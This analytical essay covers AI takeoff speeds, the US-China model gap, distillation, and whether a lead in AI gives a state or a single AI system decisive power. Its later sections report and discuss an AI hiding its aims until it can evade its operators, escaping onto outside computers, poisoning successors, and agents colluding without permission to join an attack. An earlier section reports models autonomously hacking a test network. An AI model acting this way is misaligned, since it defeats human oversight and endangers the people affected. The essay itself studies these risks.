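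Anthropic's public models have therefore not pulled away from OpenAI's, so OpenAI has probably sped up by a similar amount. But each score could be wrong by several points, and Google has released three more models since. The comparison also leaves out anything the companies keep private.

More seriously, backward-looking measurements can miss the moment when a leader pulls away. In the two-developer example, the leader is already 20 times ahead three months after it speeds up. But the follower has just reached the level the leader had six months earlier, so the measured gap is still six months. Measuring how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level would reveal the change, but this forward-looking approach requires a forecast of how fast the follower will progress.

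scaling01 made such forecasts in July 2026. They had Chinese developers reaching the level of Claude Mythos Preview between December 2026 and March 2027, or about 9 to 11 months after Anthropic announced it. On Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was already ahead of Claude Fable 5, a model of about the same level, by early November. The forecasts used Epoch AI's index and Raschka used a different one, so they may still prove right on their own terms. But the early result is a warning against assuming that a follower will keep to its past trend.

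### How much distillation explains

Distillation is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to improve one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to developers with few chips because they can pay for an expensive answer once and then train on it repeatedly.

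American and Chinese sources disagree about how much distillation matters. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and both sides have an interest in the answer. Guarding American models would slow China down much more if distillation is the main cause than if Chinese engineering is.

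The documents prove that Chinese developers use distillation, but not how much it contributes to the performance of their best models. Most examples involve passing particular skills to smaller models. Distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, and developers who use it still need advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too heavily could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

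scaling01 looked for signs of distillation in the pace of progress. Since some time between August and October 2025, Chinese developers' scores on the Artificial Analysis index had risen faster than American ones, although the Americans had more compute and better models to help them. Large-scale distillation would explain this. So would the ease of following a known path, tuning to well-known tests, or plain luck, since the comparison covers only the two fastest-improving Chinese companies.

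In 2026, American companies strengthened their defences against distillation, which provided a rough test of how much Chinese developers relied on it. For more than two months after Kimi K3, Chinese developers released no major flagship model, and some observers took this as proof that they had depended on copying. Moonshot then released Kimi K3.1 Pro. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* ("After two quiet months for Chinese models, has Kimi K3.1 Pro saved face?"), the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) calls the new model the most direct counterexample to the idea that Chinese progress is all distillation. Moonshot had already credited the jump in K3's performance to its own changes to the model's architecture and training.

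Raschka's figures support part of this. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind, so the gap narrowed after the defences were in place. That is hard to explain if distillation was the main cause and the defences worked. But nobody outside the companies knows how well the defences worked. Moonshot could also have trained on answers collected earlier, and a new architecture doesn't rule out training data from someone else's model. The evidence fits better with distillation being one of several factors than with it being the main one, but a single release isn't enough to settle the question.

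Even if distillation worked very well, the follower would not speed up at the same time as the leader. It can't learn from the leader's model until it can get the model's answers, and it then needs time to collect them and train on them. If that always took 64 days, the time by which Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed, the follower would be behind by a factor of only 1.2 when software improves threefold a year. At ten times that pace, a 64-day delay would put it behind by a factor of about 7. To keep the gap from growing, followers would have to speed up their copying as much as the leader speeds up its research.

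## Whether a lead in AI gives one state power over others

A state that is months ahead in AI gains power over a rival only if it can use the time to do something the rival can't withstand, copy or undo. Some ways of doing this, such as breaking into computers, need little more than the AI system itself. Others need a great deal of hardware. Disarming a nuclear power might take sensors across whole oceans, and outgrowing the world economy would take factories. The rival can use the same time to fix its software, hide its missiles, copy the new technology or attack the leader's data centres.

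### Breaking into computers

A single generation of models can make a large difference in hacking. The AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The network had strong security controls and, unlike those in AISI's earlier tests, no deliberately planted weak route. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that those two OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time.

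GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that both models formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its test networks. At $168 per attack, a state could pay for about 6,000 attacks with $1 million, enough to target thousands of organisations at once.

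Real targets would be harder to attack in some ways. Zero Energy had no security team watching for intruders, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. AISI also switched off the safeguards that limit hacking in the public versions, though a government working with the developer could do the same. The best-protected systems may still be out of reach. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17%, but neither solved any in the top category, "Elite". Military command networks are more likely than an ordinary company's network to resemble that category.

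At today's pace, followers would soon match what the leader can do now. In hacking, the best open models trail the leading models by roughly four to seven months. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks that leading models can do with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, the leader can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the follower can. If the leader's progress became ten times faster and the follower stayed four months behind, the leader could handle tasks more than 300 times as long.

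The leader's rivals can also use AI for defence. Chan and colleagues note that in a mostly digital field, threats and protections can both move at the speed of AI. Defenders have found and fixed flaws quickly. The developers of Linux, the operating system on most servers, patched more than a thousand in its core in one month (Martin (2026), *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). But Dave Chismon, an NCSC official, thinks AI will help attackers more because defenders can't yet use it as freely (Martin (2026), *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

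The attacks observed so far don't settle this question. In September, nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks to match the rise in patches. By late November, the NCSC had seen a marked increase in attacks that used AI, but the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, often with cheap open models (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Those attacks show what happens when hacking tools spread, but they provide little evidence of what a state could do with a model that nobody else had.

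Even an AI system that was very good at hacking would give its owner surprise and information more readily than lasting control. The leading state might steal weapon designs or shut down a power grid, but a rival that noticed could disconnect its systems, restore them and fix the flaw. When both sides use the same software, the leading state must either report a flaw to the software's maker, which gives the rival the repair too, or keep the flaw secret for an attack and leave its own computers exposed.

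### Weaknesses in encryption

The United States faced a version of that choice in 2026. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that each had discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on, while testing models it had not yet released. Because the mathematics behind these methods is itself weak, ordinary software updates can't repair them and users have to switch to different ones. The companies had told the American government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

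For an unknown period, the government therefore had information about its rivals' communications security that those rivals may have lacked, and nobody had to build a factory or weapon to get it. The companies have not named the affected algorithms or published their methods, so outsiders can't tell whether an attack would be practical. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that on 2 December the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, but that three agencies, including the NSA, said in a statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat.

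The rival can defend itself by moving to the newer post-quantum standards, which the weaknesses don't affect. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several years over this move and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. A large government or banking system may need longer. The switch could therefore take longer than the three to eight months by which Chinese models have recently trailed American ones. If the weaknesses let an opponent read encrypted data, rather than only forge signatures, switching also wouldn't protect messages the opponent had already recorded.

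However, this kind of secret is hard to keep. Two companies found the weaknesses independently within months, which suggests that a third with slightly weaker models could soon do the same. The American government also gave up part of any advantage by urging everyone to change their encryption, because it couldn't warn the operators of its own systems without warning the rest of the world.

### Disarming a nuclear power

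Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt that a technological lead would let one great power dictate to another. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in November 2025, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued that deterrence would probably survive advances in AI. Deterrence requires a second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one. When both sides have it, the outcome of a dispute depends less on who is stronger than on who is willing to run the greater risk. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States can't force Russia to give way on matters Russia considers vital.

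Lalwani describes three ways to prevent a rival's second strike. The attacker could destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons at once, disable the networks the rival's leaders use to order a launch, or build missile defences good enough to stop any missiles that survived a first strike.

Submarines make the first of these extremely difficult. They patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar. Sound travels further, but the sea distorts it and modern submarines make very little noise. AI could combine faint signals from thousands of sensors and direct underwater drones, but someone would still have to build and deploy the sensors and drones. The defender could respond with jamming or with decoys that play recordings of a submarine. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attack that missed even one submarine could be disastrous for the attacker.

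Missile launchers that travel by road are easier targets. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and AI is good at finding patterns in such data. Winter-Levy thinks AI could greatly reduce the area to search. But the defender can use simple countermeasures, such as covering roads with netting, adding decoys or driving the launchers faster.

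The attacker needs to be nearly certain of destroying the whole arsenal, which is much harder than having a good chance of destroying each weapon. Suppose a state has 100 launchers and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To have a 95% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.95% chance against each launcher.

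An attack on command networks doesn't have to succeed against each weapon separately, because one break-in might stop many from launching. A bunker 700 metres underground protects leaders from bombs, but it doesn't protect their digital links to their forces, and better hacking could make those links more vulnerable. The attacker still couldn't rehearse on the real network, and a rival that discovered the attempt might launch before it lost the ability to. Lalwani raises a similar doubt about a disarming strike, asking whether a president who heard that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon would believe it and be confident enough to act.

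The case for deterrence is weaker if takeoff is very fast, because countermeasures work only if the defender adopts them in time. A leader progressing ten times as fast as before would do five years' worth of AI research in six months, and might find a way to track launchers or enter command networks before its rival knew it needed a defence. It might also invent a method that nobody has thought of. Winter-Levy accepts that AI progress could outrun the rival's ability to adapt and open "windows of vulnerability". He adds that better analysis of data a state already collects could be almost invisible from outside, whereas filling the ocean with sensors or building large missile defences would give the rival time to react.

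He answers that even superhuman AI has to obey physics, and that armed forces take much longer to test a new capability and change their plans than a laboratory takes to invent it. People who expect a fast takeoff can plausibly reply that AI would also speed up the planning and simulated tests, but nobody can be sure that a simulation includes every decoy and hidden submarine. After a fast takeoff, the leading state could therefore be able to disarm its rival but lack good enough evidence to rely on that ability. States that depend on road launchers for deterrence and have no submarines on patrol would be in much greater danger than states that have both.

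Deterrence could also hold but become more dangerous. Lalwani and Winter-Levy warn that AI could encourage arms races and riskier nuclear postures and give leaders less time to decide. A state that fears losing its ability to retaliate might prepare to launch at the first sign of attack, even if its submarines were safe.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might become dominant without attacking anyone if its economy grew far larger than all the others combined. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) tentatively concludes that the leading AI country probably could, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep others from copying its technology.

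When two economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative size never changes. Forethought expects growth to speed up once AI and robots can do both mental and physical work, because a country can then use its output to make more labour, which produces more output. Most economists don't expect a large acceleration. Forethought illustrates its own view with a formula in which an economy's growth rate rises in proportion to its size:

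Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Y₀ is the economy's size at the start, t is time and k determines how fast it grows. Suppose the leader has 60% of world output, everyone else forms a single bloc with 40%, and k is 0.001. The leader then starts growing at 6% a year and the others at 4%.

| Years | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
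| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Under the formula, the leader's output becomes infinite after 16.7 years. That is impossible, so the formula can hold only until growth reaches some limit. The leader produces a little over twice as much as everyone else combined after 10 years, six times as much after 15, and about 50 times as much after 16.5. If growth reached its limit after 10 years, the leader would be richer than everyone else combined, but not overwhelmingly so.

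A country's starting share of world output matters because of trade. The United States produces about 25% of world output, and if all other countries traded freely with one another, their bloc would grow faster than it did. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to pull away. Forethought finds it plausible that the United States could reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and it estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. (A 25% share can't literally rise eightfold, but if the American economy grew eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, its share would be 200/275, or 73%.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

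No country can make everything it needs, especially advanced chips, so cutting off trade would be expensive. Forethought considers a scenario in which output falls to a third of its previous level in every country. The leader's economy would then recover in about 19 months if it doubled every year, or in 11 days if it doubled every week. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

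Copying is a more serious obstacle. A follower can buy a new robot and take it apart, or distil the leader's models. American companies would also want to sell AI services abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. In Forethought's example, American AI systems would tell workers in Germany how to build better robots in German factories. Those robots, and any robots they built, would be in Germany. To stop this, the American government would have to ban profitable sales and make its own citizens poorer for a while. Forethought thinks a bloc of democracies trying to outgrow authoritarian states, or a small group that had seized power, would be more likely to do this.

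A comment on the essay's LessWrong page disputes that copying is so powerful, citing Kokotajlo's argument that leaks and spying would speed up much less than research would. That objection is stronger for secret research than for goods made abroad, since a factory in Germany already has the technology. How easily others can copy the leader therefore depends largely on whether it builds its new industry at home, which would take longer.

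How soon a single company could match the world's physical capital depends heavily on how fast it can build, as a calculation by Forethought shows. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital, such as machines and buildings. A company that started with $1 trillion and doubled it every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. But Forethought estimates that just after AI matches people, the doubling time would be about a year. At that rate, the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months and would need more than eight and a half years to reach $400 trillion, even if the rest of the world's capital didn't grow. Forethought later wrote that the AI available after a software intelligence explosion would make monthly doubling more plausible.

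Past industrial mobilisations took years. In the Second World War, Ford's Willow Run plant had almost unlimited money and official support, and it took three years from the government's request to reach a bomber an hour. In the AI 2027 scenario, superintelligence makes a comparable conversion in one year. One of the scenario's authors is sceptical of this in the essay *My Takeaways From AI 2027*.

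A country that got far ahead could try to make its position permanent by taking resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. That would come late in the process, and Forethought doesn't know whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of those resources. Forethought also deliberately leaves military intervention out of its argument, although a country whose rival was approaching permanent dominance would have an obvious reason to intervene.

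### Striking first and deterrence by sabotage

If both sides believe that superintelligence will be decisive, each has a reason to act before the other. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* compares the trailing side to a state that learns its rival will have the first nuclear weapons next year, and can either submit or try something desperate to stop the programme. If the United States were on course to reach superintelligence three months before China, for example, China might consider attacking American data centres. The leader also has a reason to use its advantage before it disappears. But according to the essay, both sides might recognise the danger early enough to make a deal.

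In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using this danger to keep relations between states stable. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. Under their proposal, states would deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that came close to achieving it. The three called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. States would start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and could escalate to physical attacks on data centres. The three thought the great powers were already in roughly this position, because large data centres are easy to damage. They suggested making the steps of escalation clear and building data centres away from cities.

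A software intelligence explosion could happen in data centres that are already running. A rival could easily find the large ones, but it would also have to find out what a developer was doing in them. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. If progress were ten times faster, in six weeks a developer could make progress that would have taken more than a year at the old pace. A rival that relied on public releases would therefore notice too late. If it attacked on weak evidence instead, it might destroy an ordinary commercial project.

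Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack, which is hard to mistake. Deterrence by sabotage is less clear because it would punish research, which has no obvious point at which it becomes intolerable. A rival that acts early has to justify an attack over a danger that may never arrive, but if it waits, the leader's systems may already be good enough to defend the project. The leader has better models for finding flaws in its own networks, and the Zero Energy results suggest that a model one generation behind may achieve nothing against defences that a newer one can break. Covert sabotage is therefore likely to get harder for the follower just when it has most reason to try it, while the leader could more easily sabotage the follower.

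Sabotage also has to do lasting damage. Developers save copies of a model during training, so a cyberattack that ruins a run may set them back only days unless it also corrupts the copies. Bombing the data centre would cause a much longer delay, because a very large site takes two to three years to build, but it would be an act of war against a nuclear-armed state. The threat of an American second strike protects American data centres from China, just as China's own second strike protects it from conquest.

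This is a problem for the whole proposal. If Winter-Levy and Lalwani are right that nuclear deterrence will survive, a follower can lose the race and keep its independence, so its threat to risk nuclear war over the leader's research is hard to believe. The threat is more credible if the follower expects the leader to become able to disarm it, but the situation is then already extremely unstable. The follower's beliefs matter more here than the leader's true abilities, and Chan and colleagues warn that the mere prospect of a decisive lead could prompt rivals to take or threaten pre-emptive action. Sabotage is probably more useful for warning off slow, visible projects than for reliably stopping a sudden intelligence explosion.

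### What a lead of months is long enough for

| Route | What the leader needs besides better AI | What the rival can do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Very little, though the best defences may hold | Patch, disconnect and restore systems |
| Breaking encryption | A practical attack and access to messages | Switch to new standards, which takes months or years |
| Finding road launchers | Satellites and data it mostly has, plus weapons to strike them | Add decoys, hide and move launchers |
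| Disabling nuclear command networks | Secret access that it can't fully test | Add backups and prepare to launch sooner |
| Finding submarines, stopping missiles | Sensors and interceptors on a huge scale | See the construction and develop countermeasures |
| Outgrowing the world | Factories, robots, energy and raw materials, for years | Trade with others, copy, or intervene |

Of the ways a lead in AI could give a state power over others, only hacking and breaking encryption need software alone, and a lead of a few months is long enough to use them. Finding road-mobile missile launchers and attacking command networks also need mainly software, but before attacking a nuclear power, a leader would need proof that the attack would work, and could hardly get it without starting the war. Tracking submarines, defending against missiles and dominating the world economy all require physical construction.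 This would take years unless AI made building far faster than it has ever been, and other states could see most of the work.

A state could still use a software lead to gain the time it needs for construction. If it slowed its rival's research with cyberattacks while protecting its own secrets, it might extend its lead from months to years. The early signs of a bid for dominance might then be unexplained failures in the rival's training runs, long before any new weapon appeared.

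## Whether one AI system could pull ahead of all the others

An AI system with aims of its own could gain power in most of the ways a state could, including hacking, secret knowledge of weaknesses in encryption, and faster industrial growth. Its rivals would be other AI systems as well as governments. Researchers debated whether one such system could outpace all the others long before any AI system could do AI research.

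### Yudkowsky's case for a single winner

On a shared blog in 2008 and in person in 2011, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated whether one AI system could pull ahead of all the others. Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local increase in capability", as quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, and by "fast" he meant weeks or hours. He thought one system would become far cleverer than anything else and could soon produce technology that would take people decades to develop.

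*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) explains the feedback using the first nuclear reactor, started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in a reactor leads to an average of k new neutrons, so the reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. The Chicago reactor ran at k = 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. With the same k and no late neutrons, its output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

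For AI, k is how much further improvement each improvement makes possible, and like r in the growth models, it has a threshold at 1. The late neutrons correspond to gains that have to wait for new chip factories. An AI system that rewrites its own software, or buys or steals time on other computers, doesn't have to wait for them. Yudkowsky's main evidence that k could be well above 1 comes from evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans didn't take ten times as long as the step before it, so improvements in intelligence didn't become drastically harder to find.

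High returns alone don't produce a single winner. The country with the most knowledge doesn't keep pulling further ahead, because knowledge spreads to other countries. When Yudkowsky was writing, China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by 3%, because China could easily import what others had already worked out. Chimpanzees never caught up with early humans, because the genes behind human intelligence didn't spread to them.

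One AI system would pull away if its improvements did not spread to other systems. Yudkowsky thought this most likely if there were few leading projects, they kept their research secret, and their systems were too different to use one another's improvements. A seven-day lead could then grow until the leading system was able to shut down or restrict every rival. Bostrom calls this outcome a singleton, a world with one decision-maker at the top. With high enough returns, the other conditions hardly matter. In Yudkowsky's deliberately absurd example, a simple trick gives its discoverer superintelligence in five seconds, and nobody else is likely to find it in that time.

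### Hanson's case for many small improvements

In *Total Tech Wars*, Hanson (2008) asks what makes AI different from any other important technology. He argues that people who believe the winner of a race will take everything refuse to share or trade, and can bring about the total conflict they fear. Yudkowsky therefore needed an argument that AI would produce a single winner even if nobody expected one.

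Yudkowsky replied by describing three ways a technology could develop. If progress is smooth, no developer takes everything, even when developers keep secrets. If it is steeper, one developer pulls ahead when all of them keep their discoveries secret, but not when they share them. If there are cliffs, a single discovery can let its owner take over, even if everyone shared their earlier work. Hanson's self-fulfilling race can happen only in the second case, where sharing decides the outcome, and Yudkowsky believed AI had cliffs.

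By 2011, Hanson had narrowed the dispute to how large the undiscovered insights into building a thinking system were. He accepted that a team with a powerful enough insight might build an AI that found further insights faster than all the other teams combined, but he thought such insights were rare. Research on innovation finds that most value comes from many small improvements by different people. AI's successes had come mostly from cheaper hardware and from combining many small contributions. A system able to take over the world would also need a vast amount of specific knowledge, and he doubted that one team's system could learn it faster than everyone else.

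Hanson also looked at the only three events in the past few million years that suddenly and permanently raised growth: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. All three seemed to come mainly from better ways of spreading innovations, and the gains were shared more equally each time. On his account, humans got ahead of chimpanzees because language let them pass on what they learned, and a better brain design had little to do with it. He called this history a useful but weak guide.

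Neither man predicted the AI industry of 2026 very well. Yudkowsky expected the decisive system to be a prototype running on a 2 GHz processor, roughly the speed of an ordinary computer at the time, but the leading systems come from large companies with huge numbers of chips. He also expected systems to be too different to share improvements, but today's language models mostly use the same basic design, and distillation passes skills from one to another.

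Yudkowsky was closer than Hanson on how broad AI systems' abilities would be. He understood Hanson to expect a large population of specialised systems, and argued that an AI couldn't replace a scientist without also being able to learn many other jobs. Today's leading models write software, prove theorems and make forecasts. Two of his other conditions for one system pulling ahead hold: there are few leading projects, and they increasingly keep their research secret. But Anthropic's and OpenAI's models seem to have started improving faster at about the same time, so whatever caused this did not stay inside one company.

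### Christiano's slightly weaker system

Paul Christiano argued for gradual change in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. His argument allows for large insights and requires only that somebody builds a slightly worse system before anybody builds an extremely capable one. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later debated the essay, with Yudkowsky answering it passage by passage.

A system slightly worse than the strongest one would already make the economy grow almost as fast and give its owners almost as much military power. Developers would see this coming and invest heavily. If a company could raise money to train an AI able to take over the world, somebody could probably have raised half as much six months earlier to train one able to transform it, and made enormous profits in the meantime. The strongest system would therefore arrive in a world full of slightly weaker ones, whose owners could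 resist it.

Christiano predicts a "slow" takeoff, in which world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, so even this would be much faster than any growth the world economy has seen. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

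Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse system will precede any powerful AI, but denies that its effect will be only slightly smaller. He compares this to a nuclear reactor, where k is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next round. At k = 0.999, one extra neutron leads to about 1,000 in total before the reaction dies out, while at k = 1.001 the number of neutrons multiplies about 22,000-fold over 10,000 rounds and keeps growing. He also notes that chimpanzees have most of the biological equipment behind human intelligence but have not travelled even a tenth of the way to the Moon. Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers try to make every AI system useful. Yudkowsky thinks the example still shows that a small change in design can produce a huge range of new abilities.

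Thresholds can also come from an AI system's surroundings. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a system that could hide only 95% of what it was doing would have reason to wait, because its operators would catch it, while a system certain of hiding everything could act. People would see a sudden change in behaviour even though the system's ability to hide had grown smoothly. The weaker system might also exist too briefly to help anyone resist. Yudkowsky suggested that AI might be mediocre at improving itself for only a month, or even an hour, before becoming great at it.

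So far, that period has been much longer. METR estimates that by late 2026, AI had been noticeably speeding up Anthropic's research for about a year, which fits Christiano's account better. Yudkowsky expected regulation and slow adoption to keep economic growth on its usual path until an AI system could ignore them. Nobody has yet found a large effect of AI on world output, which fits his account better. Neither result settles the argument, because both men were mainly describing systems more capable than today's.

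Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano disagree less about the speed of progress than it seems. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson predicted that the world economy would eventually double in a month to a year. The three disagree more about how much the leading system gains from its newest improvement, which its rivals still lack. Hanson thinks it gains little, because each improvement is small and soon spreads. Christiano thinks the rivals' slightly worse versions will do most of the same things. Yudkowsky thinks one improvement could be decisive if it takes the system past a threshold.

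### How AI systems differ from states

A developer can copy an AI system onto as many chips as it has, whereas a state can't duplicate its best scientists and officers. The 20 million automated researchers in Chan and colleagues' estimate could all be copies with the same weights. They would then share any skill or bad aim that one copy picked up in training. In 2008, Yudkowsky thought that even two systems with the same source code would struggle to exchange knowledge, because each would store a concept such as "apple" differently. Language models largely avoid this problem by writing to one another in ordinary language.

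A million copies of an AI system could act as one competitor or as a million, depending on their goals. If each copy's only goal is to finish its own task, the copies may compete for chips, much as employees compete for resources. Copies pursuing the same outcome in the world have no reason to fight. Yudkowsky compares such copies to an insect colony or the cells of a brain, which share their genes and cooperate. Hanson's picture of many separate actors therefore depends on the systems' goals as well as their number.

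An AI system is also much weaker than a state in one important way, because it runs on chips that somebody else owns and can switch off. A copy that escaped with only a few of its developer's chips would soon fall behind the systems that stayed. A system would do better to stay where the chips are and hide its aims, which is why concealment matters so much in Yudkowsky's argument. Chan and colleagues warn that more capable systems might keep running outside their operators' computers, in networks that would be hard to contain.

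Unlike states, AI systems help to build their successors. Chan and colleagues warn that a system with bad aims could "poison" the development of its successors. It could then gain influence without openly competing with anyone. But it would first have to know how to give a successor particular aims, and its own developers can't yet do that reliably.

### Whether several systems would check one another

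If several systems were about equally capable, each might stop the others from seizing control. In a comment on Hanson's post, Yudkowsky illustrated why an AI that didn't care about people might try anyway. In his example, trading with others is worth 10 to the AI, and taking over the universe is worth 1,000. If failure is worth nothing, the AI does better by trying whenever its chance of success is above 1%. If taking over were worth only 20, it would need a chance above 50%. The more a system values taking over relative to trading, the lower its rivals must push its chance of success to deter it.

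The rivals might also join in. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart communicated without permission. Over 90% of those already active on their main message board joined an attack on another company, partly to help their "peers". Systems from rival companies might behave differently, since these agents came from one developer and had similar tasks. But the case is strong evidence against relying on copies of a system to police one another.

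Systems from different companies might also cooperate if they could make agreements they trusted. Yudkowsky suggests that AI systems could do this by inspecting each other's code, and that people might be left out of the agreements because nobody can inspect a person in the same way. Today's systems can't be checked this way either, because nobody can reliably tell what a neural network will do by reading its weights.

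Even if AI systems did keep one another in check, they would protect only what they valued. Yudkowsky compares people in an economy of AI systems to a country that nobody can invest in. Brain cells fire at most a few hundred times a second and people can't install better software in their brains, so a fast AI would gain little by explaining its ideas to them.

Hanson is more hopeful, because most conflicts today take place under systems of peace and property in which winners rarely harm others much. Under such systems, people might live on what they own even if AI did all the work. But he quotes the researcher Carl Shulman's objection that people could keep their wealth only if the AI workers were obedient, and that whoever controlled an obedient workforce of that size could also use it to take over the world.

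### Fast and slow takeoffs

The number of comparable AI systems depends on how long the leader takes to get beyond its rivals' reach, compared with how far they lag behind it. The gaps measured in late 2026 give a rough idea of that lag.

| Time the leader needs | Developers with a comparable system |
|---|---|
| One week | Probably one |
| Six months | Three or four: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and perhaps Moonshot |
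| Three years | Most serious developers, plus anyone with enough chips to run the best open models |

The first row is uncertain because Epoch AI's index is far too imprecise to show whether Anthropic and OpenAI were within a week of each other. The table also assumes that the gaps stay the same, but they may change if one company keeps a much better model private.

In the one-week case, people's safety would depend almost entirely on the aims of a single system, and nobody would have time to correct a mistake. With several systems, a partial success could still be worth a lot. Yudkowsky points out that if one system in a million cared about people and all the systems divided the universe peacefully, people would still get a millionth of it, which is an enormous amount. He still preferred a single well-meaning system, because many systems able to attack one another would waste resources on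 defence and nobody could stop the cruellest of them from abusing the minds they controlled.

A slow takeoff also gives people more time to notice dangerous behaviour and fix it. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* considers a slow takeoff more likely to end well, though not clearly safer in every respect. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* is much more pessimistic, guessing that most biological humans would die within 10 to 80 years, even with a smooth takeoff and a somewhat kind superintelligence, unless developers had first built extremely robust safeguards.

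Competition makes those safeguards harder to build. Yudkowsky expects a careful project to have its AI prove that each change to itself is safe before making it, which would slow the project down even if it had more chips or better researchers than its rivals. A project far ahead of the others could accept some of that delay without losing its lead, but if four projects were a few months apart, whichever did the least checking could move ahead.

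## How slower progress changes the contest

Slower progress can help either the leader or the follower, depending on what causes it and when it affects each of them. In the earlier example, two developers each improve their software threefold a year, and the leader is six months ahead, which makes its software 1.7 times as efficient. Suppose gains become harder to find beyond the leader's present level, so that software there improves only 1.3-fold a year. The follower keeps its old pace for six months, until it reaches that level. It is still six months behind, but the leader's software is now only √1.3, or 1.14, times as efficient as the follower's. If software can't improve beyond that level at all, the follower catches up.

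A shortage of chips or electricity could slow both developers at the same time. The leader then stays 1.7 times ahead, and the follower needs about 25 months instead of six to reach the leader's present level. An agreement to slow down equally has the same effect. If the leader pauses alone, the follower overtakes it after six months.

One year later (follower's software at the start = 1):

| Case | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Time the follower needs to reach the leader's level |
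|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows | 5.2 | 3 | 1.7 | 6 months |
| Gains get harder beyond the leader's level | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.14 | 6 months |
| Both slow on the same day, through shortage or agreement | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 25 months |
| Plateau at the leader's level | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1 | None |
| Both halt by agreement | 1.7 | 1 | 1.7 | Never, while the halt lasts |
| Leader halts alone | 1.7 | 3 | 0.6 | Already six months ahead |

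These figures assume that the follower copies nothing. Real followers do copy, so a shared slowdown would probably not hold them back for the full 25 months.

### What decides a slower contest

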